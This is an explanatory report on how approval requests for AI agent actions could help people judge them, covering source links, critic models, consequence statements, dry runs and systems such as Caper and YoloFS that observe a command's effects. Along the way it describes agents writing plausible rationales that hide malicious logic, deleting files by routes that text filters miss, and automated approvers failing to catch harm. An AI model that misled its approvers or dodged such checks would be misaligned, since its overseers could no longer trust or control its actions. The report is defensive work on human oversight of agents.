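Someone reviewing finished work can check it against the facts. The aquarium's prices are on its website, and a wrong total does no harm until the family buys the passes. An approver has to judge an action before its result exists, because refusing the deletion after it has run is useless. The participants in the second and third studies also spent about four to nine minutes on each answer, and nobody will spend that long on each of a hundred approval requests a day.

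In other ways, approving one action is easier than checking a finished task, which may involve dozens of steps. The approver can also ask for a change before any damage occurs, if the software allows it. Magentic-UI requests approval for actions that it can't reverse, and four participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative at that point instead of only accepting or rejecting.

The accuracy figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often people would approve unsafe actions. Also, participants in the second and third studies judged only whether an answer was correct and did not authorize anything. The mistake of treating a sensible plan as proof that each step is sound seems more likely to carry over to approvals, since approvers have even less time to check the details.

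### Linking each claim to its source

A request could link every claim in its explanation to a source. "The folder contains only build output" could link to a list of the folder's files, and "as you asked" could link to the user's message. In the disk-space example, an approver who followed the second link would see that the message never mentions the build folder.

The evidence for links is mixed. In Fok and Weld's review, passages from trusted sources helped people answer factual questions. In the Microsoft Research studies, participants liked being able to jump from a claim to a screenshot, but their accuracy with citations was middling in the second study, and they caught no more errors with the linked interface in the third. Wang and colleagues' test of a ledger of linked records had too little room for improvement to show a benefit.

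A participant in the second study pointed out one likely reason. Citations direct the reader to the sources the agent used, so the reader can check those but doesn't see the ones the agent ignored. If the only copy of last month's release is in a subfolder, a link to the first 20 filenames could support the claim "contains only build output" while leaving out the release.

A real source can also be wrong. If the project's instructions contained a false line about `BUILD_DIR`, a link to it would prove only that someone wrote it. Looking up `BUILD_DIR` in the agent's shell would provide a far better source, particularly if ordinary software ran the lookup and copied the result, because the model then couldn't misquote it or choose a line that made its proposed action look better.

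### Having a second model argue against the action

A second model could write the case for refusing an action, to be shown beside the agent's rationale. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this in approval requests. Fok and Weld describe a related design in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. They think it could stop people from fixating on the first answer they see, but note that such designs take more time and effort. Srinivasan and Thomason report the closest supporting result. Their method, which included showing people who trusted an AI highly reasons why it might be wrong, reduced mistakes.

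A critic that objects to every request gives the approver no information about which ones are dangerous. We can use the inequality to see what a more selective critic could do. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, that the critic objects to 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones, and that the losses and the five-minute check are the same as before.

| When the user does the five-minute check | Checks | Time spent checking | Expected loss prevented |
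|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 10,000 | 833 hours | 360 hours |
| Only after an objection | 1,008 | 84 hours | 324 hours |

The check is worthwhile only when the critic is used. But 999 of the critic's 1,008 objections are false alarms, and someone who has investigated 50 false alarms may stop investigating. Anthropic's testers refused much less often as a session went on, although they were answering ordinary requests, not warnings.

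The content of the objection therefore matters as much as its accuracy. "This command could be dangerous" is true of every `rm`, so the user still has to do the whole five-minute check. "Nobody has looked up `BUILD_DIR` since the agent opened this shell" identifies what to check, and software could confirm the claim from the log and offer to look up the variable. A critic that writes objections like this lowers C, while one that writes eloquent warnings mostly raises the user's estimate of p, whether or not the proposal is safe.

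### Showing the action before the rationale

Many requests show a friendly one-sentence explanation above the command. Showing the command first might let approvers form their own view before they read the agent's explanation. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which seeing an explanation before deciding anchored people to the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize an experiment that tested designs meant to make people think before relying on an AI, including a delay before its explanation appeared. With these designs, people accepted less wrong advice, but also less correct advice. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A similar delay in an approval request might lead people to approve both unsafe and legitimate actions less often, without making them better at telling the two apart.

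Neither source tests the effect of showing an action before or after its rationale. The action in an approval request is already the agent's recommendation, so showing it first delays only the argument for it. People can also skip to the line they find easiest to read. For someone who can't read shell commands, that line will be the rationale wherever it appears, unless a structured preview replaces the command at the top.

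Changing the order creates no extra work for the approver, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. A stronger version would hide the rationale until the approver clicks a button or picks the target folder from a short list. That makes every request more work to review, and makes more sense for deletions and payments than for running tests.

### What OWASP advises about rationales written by a model

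OWASP (2025), a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security guidance, lists "human-agent trust exploitation" among the ten most critical security risks of AI agents. More than 100 experts helped develop the list. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. They present all ten risks as having already happened, but they name no example for this one or three others.

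For this risk, the list recommends that systems that interact with users provide a "plain-language risk summary (not model-generated rationales)" and a clear way to report suspicious behaviour. Velida quotes this advice in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, which explains how he applied the guidance to an agent that answers questions about his health data. He takes the advice to mean that developers should write the summary, because a model might rationalize its own errors.

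The quoted advice allows rationales on the screen but not as the source of the risk summary, which is more defensible than banning them outright. Velida's own example shows why the advice is hard to follow. His agent displays a fixed banner telling users that its summaries aren't medical advice. The model can't alter the banner, but the banner is also the same for every answer. For a deletion, a fixed sentence with computed values, such as "This will permanently delete 1,204 files from `/home/ana/app/build`", would follow the advice and still be specific.

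Another quoted guideline recommends labels such as "low certainty" or "unverified source" to make users question high-impact actions. These labels would help only if software assigned them based on what it had checked, because a model that guessed what a folder contains from its name could easily label the guess as certain.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* similarly advises code reviewers to look at every changed file rather than approve an agent's pull request based on its description. It warns that reviewers who focus on the change they asked for overlook the others, and calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, though it cites no measurements.

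Some attacks target the explanation or the check directly. *OWASP ASI09*, a page about the same risk by the security company PointGuard AI, lists agents that invent plausible rationales to hide malicious logic, and previews that look read-only but have side effects. Such previews are a reason to be careful with quick checks. If a preview resolved `$(./find-build-dir)` by running the program, viewing it would run the agent's code before the user had decided whether to approve it.

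OWASP's advice seems to rest more on expert judgment than on experiments. Two months after the list appeared, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) described its study of 303 people as the first large one to measure how easily a compromised agent can deceive its users.

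## Describing consequences instead of mechanics

A plain-language summary of a command can describe its mechanics, such as which setting it changes, or its consequences, such as who will be able to read a file afterwards. Both kinds can be true and easy to read, but an approver needs more technical knowledge to judge a summary of the mechanics.

### One permission change at four levels

Suppose a payroll clerk keeps `salaries.csv` on a server shared with colleagues and asks an agent to let Ben see it. The clerk and the payroll group can already read the file. The agent proposes `chmod o+r salaries.csv`. `chmod` changes who may use a file, `o` stands for everyone except the owner and the file's group, and `+r` adds permission to read.

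| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Operation | Adds read permission for "others" to `salaries.csv`. |
| New state | Every account on this server has permission to read `salaries.csv`. |
| What people can now do | Ben and 13 other people will be able to read the pay of all 212 employees. |
| What the user wanted | You asked to let Ben see the file, not the other 13. |

Anyone who knows `chmod` can write the first statement from the command alone. The second also requires knowing the file's existing permissions. The third requires knowing what the file contains, who has an account on the server, and whether those people can get into the folder that holds the file. If they can't, the command changes the file's permissions but nobody gains access. The fourth requires knowing what the user asked for.

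An action's mechanics are the operation and the new state it produces, while its consequences start with what people can do as a result. Someone who has never heard of file permissions can't judge whether to object from a description of the operation or the new state, but easily can from "13 other people will be able to read everyone's pay". The boundary is sometimes less clear, as when a command deletes the only copy of a contract and anyone would understand that the new state ("the contract no longer exists") is a loss.

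*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) labels recorded computer actions at several levels, and its "consequences" include low-level changes such as switching a control on or opening a window. An approver would still have to work out how such a change affects anyone.

Hossain and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether the consequence of an action is one they wanted. In their example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The approval screen quotes that restriction, then shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label the action a violation. This lets users change their minds about what they allowed, although someone in a hurry might not notice the conflict.

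### Hard cases

Two different commands can have the same effect. `chmod 644 salaries.csv` sets all of the file's permissions at once, and on the clerk's file it has the same result as `chmod o+r salaries.csv`. Both requests should therefore carry the same consequence statement. But if the payroll group had no access to begin with, `chmod 644` would also let the group read the file. A command's consequences depend on the state of the file, so software can't determine them from the command alone.

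A statement of consequences that lists only changed files would be blank for a command that just reads a secret. If an agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, for example, the keys to a cloud account become part of the text its model processes. The company that runs the model usually receives the keys, and the agent could include them in a later command or message.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while only 23.4% ruled out deletion. "Read-only" would be a poor summary of an action for many of these people, because it describes what happens to the file, and they also care who learns its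 contents.

Some changes take effect only later. Suppose an agent adds a line to `~/.profile`, a file that many shells read at login, and the line puts a project's folder first in the list of places where the shell looks for programs. The line does nothing until the next login, after which typing `rm` could run a program of that name from the project's folder. Telling the approver that the change has "no immediate effect" would be true but misleading, so the description has to include when the effect begins.

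*From Interaction to Impact*, a paper by Apple researchers (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes immediate effects from future ones and from those that are lasting or hard to notice. One participant in the researchers' workshops had accidentally changed the difficulty setting in a language-learning app. She didn't notice at first, but the change had a large and lasting effect on her learning.

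Other effects are only likely. If an agent restarts a database, every program connected to it will lose its connection. An import that has been running all night will probably fail, and customers might see errors. "Restarts the database" omits these effects, but "customers will see errors" presents a possible effect as certain. A better description would be "Disconnects 12 programs. The nightly import is one of them and will probably have to start again." If the software can't tell what the 12 programs are doing, the description should include that too. Hossain and colleagues' system, for example, reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

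### Why outcomes might be easier to judge

The argument for describing consequences is that approvers care about outcomes, many of them can't work out the outcomes from the mechanics, and software can describe them briefly and accurately.

Salerno and colleagues' results support the first claim. The people they interviewed considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. Of the people they surveyed, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But when asked how they handle requests, 31.8% reported checking the named file and 25.2% reported checking the command or title. They may check these details because current requests show little else.

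People care about different outcomes, so someone has to choose which to show. In *Effectively Communicate Risks for Diverse Users*, Bartsch and Volkamer asked seven security experts and seven other people to sort 67 websites by what would happen if an attacker took over their account. The consequences they mentioned, such as losing money, being embarrassed or having someone post in their name, varied widely from person to person. Zhang and colleagues' classification has 35 specific categories, far too many to show in one request. A developer who leaves out the category that matters to a particular user makes part of that user's decision for them.

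The same sorting task supports the second claim. When discussing risks, experts mentioned a consequence in 63% of their arguments and a concrete one in 47%, compared with 37% and 20% for the others. These percentages are rough because each group had only seven people, but people in a larger survey also had difficulty naming consequences. Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, asked people to name risks of using the internet and the consequences of each. They gave 1,277 usable consequences and another 576 answers that weren't consequences. A typical one gave "my account is hacked" as the consequence of someone hacking your account.

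Experts can lose useful information when a consequence statement replaces the command. An administrator who reads `chmod o+r` can see that the agent has chosen a very broad permission, and that adding Ben to the payroll group might be better. The statement shows that 13 other people will gain access, but not how to avoid it. Keeping the exact command below the statement would solve most of this problem, but would make the request longer.

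The weakest claim is that software can state outcomes truthfully. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of trained annotators sorted recorded phone actions into five categories of reversibility and agreed only 55.5% of the time. Some categories are similar, such as "requires several steps to undo" and "must be undone within a certain time", so the figure overstates the annotators' confusion. The same annotators agreed 95% of the time on whether an action's overall impact was minimal, moderate or significant. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 were unreliable on the subtler categories, though today's models may do better.

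A consequence statement can be wrong, like any other explanation, and it may be more persuasive because it leaves less for the approver to work out. Hossain and colleagues call it "a new point of trust" and want every claim to link to the recorded events behind it. They found fewer unsafe approvals with their statements, though with considerable uncertainty, and they didn't test whether people notice false ones.

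Thinking in terms of consequences also doesn't guarantee better decisions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about the consequences they would accept. These rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decisions for later, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions. The experiment tested rules, not the wording of requests, but it is a reason not to expect too much from wording.

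### Two true statements about one deletion

Suppose a user's disk is nearly full, and an agent proposes emptying the downloads folder. The request could carry either of these statements:

- "Frees 4 GB."
- "Deletes 1,240 files, 3 of which have no other copy."

Both are true and describe consequences, but the first mentions only what the user gains, while the second mentions what the user might lose. This is a framing problem, because a writer can push the approver towards yes or no by choosing which facts to mention.

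Including the right facts doesn't remove the problem. "Deletes 1,240 files, 99.8% of which have another copy" gives almost the same information as the second statement but sounds much safer. Neither helps the user decide whether the three files without another copy matter. They could be old receipts, or one could be a signed contract, so naming them would be more useful than counting them.

An agent asked to free space is likely to describe deleting files as freeing space, even with no intention to mislead. A nervous developer might prefer "Permanently destroys 1,240 of your files", but that wording would discourage people from approving harmless clean-ups. A safer approach would be to set the order of information before anyone knows what the agent will propose. For instance, every request could list losses the user can't undo, then the benefit. This order will probably bias people somewhat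 towards caution, but users usually know the benefit already because they asked for it.

### What a fair statement contains

A fixed set of questions also limits how much a writer can leave out. Four questions cover most of what an approver needs to know:

| Question | Changing the permission | Emptying the folder |
|---|---|---|
| What does it affect? | `salaries.csv`, which lists employees' pay | Everything in the downloads folder |
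| How much? | 212 employees | 1,240 files, 4 GB |
| Who will be able to see it? | Ben and 13 others, as well as the payroll group | Nobody new |
| Can you reverse it? | You can withdraw the permission, but not copies people have made | Yes for 1,237 files, no for `contract.pdf` and 2 others |

"Nobody new" is worth including even though it reports no change, because without it the approver couldn't tell whether the software had checked. As the hard cases show, a statement also needs to include the timing of any delayed effect and the likelihood of any uncertain one.

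Whether an action can be undone is the hardest question to answer in a word. The clerk can restore the old setting with `chmod o-r salaries.csv`, but 13 people will still know what they read. Zhang and colleagues note that some apps let users retract a message only for the first two minutes, and that an order is easy to cancel until it ships. Cancelling may also leave traces, such as a confirmation email.

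*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates three kinds of action. People can completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on a form they haven't submitted. They can only compensate for others, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken notification. Some actions, such as a completed payment, they can't take back at all. The paper's design forbids any display that suggests an undo where none exists. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that requests show whether and how the user can roll the action back, with stronger warnings when they can't. "You can restore these files from last night's backup" is more useful than "reversible", because the user can check that the backup exists.

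The whole statement shown to the clerk could read: "Ben and 13 other people will be able to read `salaries.csv`, which lists the pay of 212 employees. You can withdraw the permission later, but not any copies they make." Reading it takes about ten seconds, which is a short time to spend on a decision about sharing pay data, though it is long when the clerk is on the fortieth request of the day.

### Warnings that name a specific harm

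Light Blue Touchpaper's *Reading this may harm your computer* (2014) summarizes research by David Modic and a colleague on malware warnings, where the reader also decides whether to continue despite a danger. People ignored a general warning that a web page "might harm your computer", but took notice of a specific one that the page would try to infect the computer with malware designed to steal their bank and credit card details. Both warnings describe a consequence, so describing consequences instead of mechanics may achieve little if the description is vague.

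Explicit warnings put people off in some cases and attract them in others. In *Effects of Warning Explicitness on Consumer Product Purchase Intentions*, Vaubel (1990) asked 66 people about common household products and found they were more likely to choose those whose warnings didn't spell out the possible injuries. But in *Purchase intentions for products as related to preferences for explicitness in warnings*, Vaubel (1991) found that people overwhelmingly preferred explicit warnings on unfamiliar products. Perhaps they wanted to know the risks, or trusted a manufacturer that disclosed them. An agent's detailed account of a danger might likewise make some users more cautious and others more confident in the agent.

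### Permission requests with the user's own data

Harbach and colleagues tested a version of Android's permission screen that showed concrete consequences. The standard screen at the time listed abstract capabilities, such as reading contacts. Their version showed three of the phone owner's contacts and stated that the app would have access to them. For storage access, it cycled through the owner's photos and stated that the app could delete them.

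Participants chose apps for six purposes, such as taking notes or checking the weather. Each time, they could install either of two suitable apps or neither, and one app always requested more permissions than the other. In the laboratory, 36 people used their own phones. Another 332 took part online, where the contacts and photos belonged to an invented friend. The table averages the online results over the six choices.

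| Choice | Ordinary screen | Screen with examples |
|---|---|---|
| App requesting more permissions | 47% | 32% |
| App requesting fewer permissions | 46% | 46% |
| Neither | 7% | 21% |

With the examples, installations fell on average only for the apps that requested more permissions. Fear alone should have reduced installations of both kinds, so the pattern looks like better judgment, but the results varied by app. Installations of a game that requested no permissions rose from 49% to 68%. Among the note-taking apps, installations of the one requesting fewer permissions fell from 79% to 58%, while the other stayed at about 13%. Some people may also have switched to the apps that requested fewer permissions, which would hide refusals of those apps. None of the apps was malicious, so the results don't measure how often people approve unsafe apps.

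Fear probably contributed. When asked how afraid the screen had made them that John would lose data, a third of the people who saw the examples gave the highest rating, compared with 8% of those who saw the ordinary screen. People also looked at the new screen for longer, with a median of 5.3 seconds online instead of 2.5. The new screen also had larger headings and different wording, so these changes or its novelty may explain some of the difference.

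Harbach acknowledges that an app with access to photos is unlikely to delete them, and that people might stop paying attention if the extreme examples never come true. An approval request has an advantage here because it concerns one action, so it can show the three files that the command will delete instead of examples of what a future command might delete.

Showing people their personal details isn't enough by itself to make them pay attention. Harbach cites an experiment by Egelman in which a sign-in screen showed users the information from their Facebook profiles that a website would receive. Most ignored it. They had already given that information to Facebook, so they may not have seen much further harm in sharing it.

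### Browser warnings that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google Chrome warns users when it can't confirm that their connection to a website is private. In 2014, the warning explained that the site's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity, came from an issuer the operating system didn't trust. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced this description of the mechanics with a description of the consequence, which was that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards".

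The researchers tested how well people understood this text and the warnings of four existing browsers, using 7,537 survey responses. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the warning while checking email. The share who correctly answered that a hacker might read the email was 37.7% with the old Chrome text and 49.2% with the new text. The only other answer was that the computer might get malware, so even with the new text, people did no better than if they had guessed.

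The new text didn't help people work out which data was at risk. When the warning concerned a bank's website, 18% of people correctly chose bank statements, whether they saw Chrome's old text or the new one. Most people thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computers. Felt and colleagues had wanted the text to be brief, simple and specific, but they found that these aims conflicted and chose to keep it brief and simple.

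A field experiment then measured how often Chrome users heeded the warning and did not continue to the site.

| Text | Design | Users who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | Original | 30.9% |
| Consequence | Original | 32.1% |
| Consequence | New | 58.3% |

Even with more than 4,000 warnings in each row, the difference between the two texts could be due to chance. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", along with the technical explanation. After Google released the design to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

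Nobody knows which of these warnings involved real attacks, so we can't tell from the results whether people got better at distinguishing dangerous connections from safe ones. The design was meant to work even on people who didn't read the text, which suggests that it mostly made people more likely to turn back. That is reasonable for a warning most people see no more than once a month. Approval requests appear dozens of times a day, usually for harmless actions, and the same design would make each one easier to refuse than to approve.

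The failure of the new text is weaker evidence against consequence statements than it appears, because Chrome couldn't tell whether an attacker was present or which data the user had stored on the site. The text could therefore describe a possible theft only in general terms. Felt and colleagues suggest trying much more specific warnings, such as showing users their own Facebook login details in a warning about Facebook. For `salaries.csv`, software could look up the 13 names before the clerk decides.

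## How software can find out what an action will do

A command rarely contains enough information to establish whether a statement about its consequences, such as "13 other people will be able to read `salaries.csv`", is true. Software can look for the missing facts by applying rules to the command's text, using a tool's own preview mode, having a language model predict the result, or running the command in an isolated copy and checking what changes.

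Take the Makefile in which an agent replaced `build` with a dot, so that `make clean` now empties the project's top folder. If the agent then asks to run `make clean`, the developer might see any of these (the file count is invented):

| Method | What the developer might read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Runs a command from the project's Makefile." | Nothing has opened the Makefile |
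| Preview mode (`make -n clean`) | `rm -rf ./*` | Shows a command, not its effects |
| Prediction | "Deletes everything in the top folder except hidden files." | The model may have misread the code |
| Trial execution | "Deleted 212 files, including everything in `src`." | Describes one run in one copy |

### Rules that read the command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that relies mostly on rules. It rewrites a command into a standard form, undoing simple encodings, and parses it. It then scores the command's structure, the kind of program it runs, the files it names and any match with known dangerous patterns. The checker allows or blocks the command based on a weighted sum of these scores, and a language model judges some of the borderline cases.

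Under the rules, an action's score depends on its context. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the operating system, gets a low score, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which shells run at login, gets a high one. Reading a password file also gets a high score, even though it changes nothing.

On Liu and colleagues' main test, the checker took about 2 milliseconds per command and wrongly flagged 0.91% of safe commands. If the test had equal numbers of safe and dangerous commands, their published scores imply that it caught about 76% of the dangerous ones. That is good for commands whose danger is visible in the text, but the checker doesn't read the code a command runs, so it can't tell a harmless `make clean` from a destructive one.

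*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that judged the text of a command instead of its effect. If a filter blocks `rm`, an agent can delete the same file with `find -delete` or a line of Python. Approval requests had the same weakness in 31 reports, including one about a request to run `python3 setup.py`.

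### Dry runs

Some tools have a dry run, a mode that reports what the tool would change without changing it. Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other cloud resources, has one called `plan`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the user's configuration files and lists the changes needed to make the resources match the files. When asked to apply the configuration, Terraform normally makes a new plan from the system's actual state and waits for the user to approve it.

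A plan can go out of date if someone else changes the system before the user applies it. The user can save the plan to a file and have Terraform carry out only the changes in that file. A plan can also be wrong from the start if the user skips the check of current resources to make planning faster. HashiCorp warns that doing so may produce an incomplete or incorrect plan.

Plans can overstate changes too. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when applying it made only one. Terraform had to read some data again during the real run and couldn't determine beforehand that the data would be the same. The error was on the cautious side, but people who often see planned changes that never happen may start to ignore them.

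Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, performs its dry run on the server. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes the proposed change and returns the result without saving it, and that the command `kubectl diff` compares this result with the live version. The comparison therefore includes changes the server makes, which the user's file wouldn't show. Some values can still differ in the real run, because the server generates random names, identifiers and timestamps (Kubernetes' *KEP-576*).

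The Kubernetes server may also call outside programs before it accepts a change, and those programs might do something permanent during a preview, or dry run. Kubernetes requires their developers to prevent this, and it rejects a dry run that would call a program that doesn't support dry runs.

PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, offers a dry run for many commands through the `-WhatIf` option. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* gives an example in which `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` lists three files that the command would delete, including `importantfile.txt`. An approver needs to see these file names instead of the asterisk.

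The list's accuracy depends on how each command's author implemented the option. PowerShell also doesn't reliably pass `-WhatIf` on when a function in one script module (a package of PowerShell code) calls a function in another. The second function may then make real changes while the user thinks they are seeing a preview. Marquette calls this very dangerous. Software that ran `-WhatIf` automatically to fill in an approval request could cause the damage the request was meant to prevent.

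Many shell commands, including `rm`, have no dry run. `make` has one, which shows the deletion in the developer's Makefile, but if the Makefile called a script instead, `make -n clean` would print only the script's name.

### Predictions by a language model

A language model can predict an action's effects without running anything or getting help from the tool, so it can be used for payments and other actions that are unsafe to try out. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, website or phone app will show next. In one example, an agent taps "Buy Now" and the model predicts the checkout screen.

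The accuracy of such predictions depends heavily on the program. In *CWM* (2025), a model correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 94% of the time. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that when predicting the output of machine-learning programs, a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as programs made more decisions during a run, but Gemini 3 Pro's did not, so stronger models may overcome this problem.

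A correct prediction of a command's output can still leave out its consequences. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the correct prediction can be blank whether the command deletes a temporary file or the only copy of last month's release.

### Caper runs the command before anyone decides

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Caper, a system they built to observe an action's effects instead of predicting them. In their example, a user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, this deletes only the `build` folder. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's Git history because the Makefile is different.

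The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and no network access. For each shell command, Caper does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records the files it reads or changes, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the command's output yet.
3. It turns this record into a short effects report. The report leaves out routine activity and lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes a diff.
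4. It gives the report to an approver, along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. The approver is a language model, separate from the agent, which answers "allow" or "block" with a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

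In one test, an agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, which was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The script also read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers. The full record of the run was 165 KB, but the report listed the credentials file, the output and the failed connections in 3.4 KB. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need to read credentials or contact those servers.

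Caper runs an allowed command only once and keeps the result. The approver is therefore judging changes that have already happened in the container. Unlike the changes in a Terraform plan, these can't be altered between the preview and the action.

### Why observed effects separated safe from unsafe commands

To test Caper, Wu, Chen and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The tool might be a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts, or a compiled program whose source code is gone. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request, files and command, but the tool did only what the user asked.

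With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when every command ran without approval. With six existing systems, the rate ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%, including 69.6% for CARE and 62.7% for the automated reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers ran Anthropic's reviewer with the same OpenAI model as Caper, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic supplies it.

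They also varied what Caper's approver could see:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects seems to have prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed ones, but the difference is four tasks and could be due to chance. The approver blocked 63 of 102 harmless commands when it saw predictions and only one when it saw observations, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

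An approver that sees only the request and the command gets identical information about a dangerous task and its harmless twin, so however strict or lenient it is, it can treat them differently only by luck. TS-Guard, an existing system, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of twins, which gives a d′ of zero. An effects report differs between the two because it lists the damaged file only for the dangerous task. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of twins, for a d′ of about 3.3.

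The failure of predictions is harder to explain. The model making each prediction could read the files that the command used, up to three levels deep. It couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver understandably blocked all 24 harmless twins that contained one. But the approver also blocked half of the twins whose code was readable. Wu, Chen and colleagues think that predictions left the approver uncertain. If so, it might block fewer harmless commands if predictions were more accurate or it had more reason to trust them.

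The details in the report mattered too. Without diffs, the number of overwritten files that the approver failed to save rose from 3 to 10, while the number for deleted files hardly changed. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious, but it may show an overwrite only as a change in file size. In another test, a database migration secretly dropped three tables, and the report showed only that the file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver correctly suspected a loss of data. But databases also shrink when software harmlessly compacts them, so the names of the missing tables would have been more useful to a person.

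Eight dangerous tasks ended in harm when the approver saw the conversation along with the command and its observed effects, but only one did when the conversation was left out. The user's request may have made some of the damage look like part of the job. The test favoured an approver that couldn't see the conversation, because the user had never authorized the damage. In ordinary work, users often do want files deleted, so an approver has to know what they asked for.

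The benefit was smaller on 682 tasks from a benchmark made by other researchers, which covers a wider range of harms. Harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%.

A language model made all of these decisions. It received every report and was not subject to fatigue. The results show that observed effects contain the information needed to distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one, but not that people would use it. In Wirbelwind's game, most players approved `npm run analyze` while the harmful script was on the screen.

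### YoloFS leaves the final decision to the user

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can keep working as if they had been applied. After each command, it sees a list of affected files and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them.

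Undoing an action can't reverse the leak of a secret, so YoloFS stops a program that tries to open a sensitive file and asks a question such as "Read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`?", which names a file that holds a private login key. The question is about the file access itself, so it looks the same whether the agent used `cat` or a malicious package tried to read the key during a build. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Software answered all the questions, so the experiment measured how often people would have to decide, not how well they would decide.

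Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden damage. It noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the task. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal for a deployment. The changes were still waiting for the user's review, so a person could have caught the mistake.

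YoloFS left 35.3% of dangerous tasks harmed in the test of Caper, but that comparison is not entirely fair to it. Wu, Chen and colleagues judged the files as they stood before the user's review, and their version of YoloFS didn't ask about sensitive files. The 35.3% is better understood as the share of dangerous tasks in which the user would still have had to notice the damage, and nobody tested how often users would notice it.

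### What people do with observed results

Many people already check AI-written code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 52.8% of the researchers who described their checks said they ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, 22.5% inspected the output, 19.4% read the code, and 2.8% asked the AI to explain it. An approver normally can't check a command by running it, because running it is what needs approval. Software could make this check possible by running the command in an isolated copy of the system first, but a deletion can run without errors and still remove the wrong files.

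*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing a program's values as it runs helps people judge AI-written code. The study's editor ran Python code continuously and showed variables' values beside each line. Of the 17 participants, most of them students, eight used this display. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add commands to print any intermediate values they wanted to see.

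Participants chose among five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. Three people without live values accepted a suggestion that handled ties wrongly. The other task involved calculations on a table of data about dogs, and three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking. Everyone with live values judged the suggestions correctly on both tasks. But the groups were so small that the difference on either task could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

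Five of the eight people with live values found the error by noticing from those values that several pairs were tied. Only one person in the other group found it that way. One person who missed the error had trusted a comment at the top of the code, which said that ties were resolved alphabetically, but the code did not do this. An approver who reads a false description of an action is in the same situation. Live values could have exposed the false comment.

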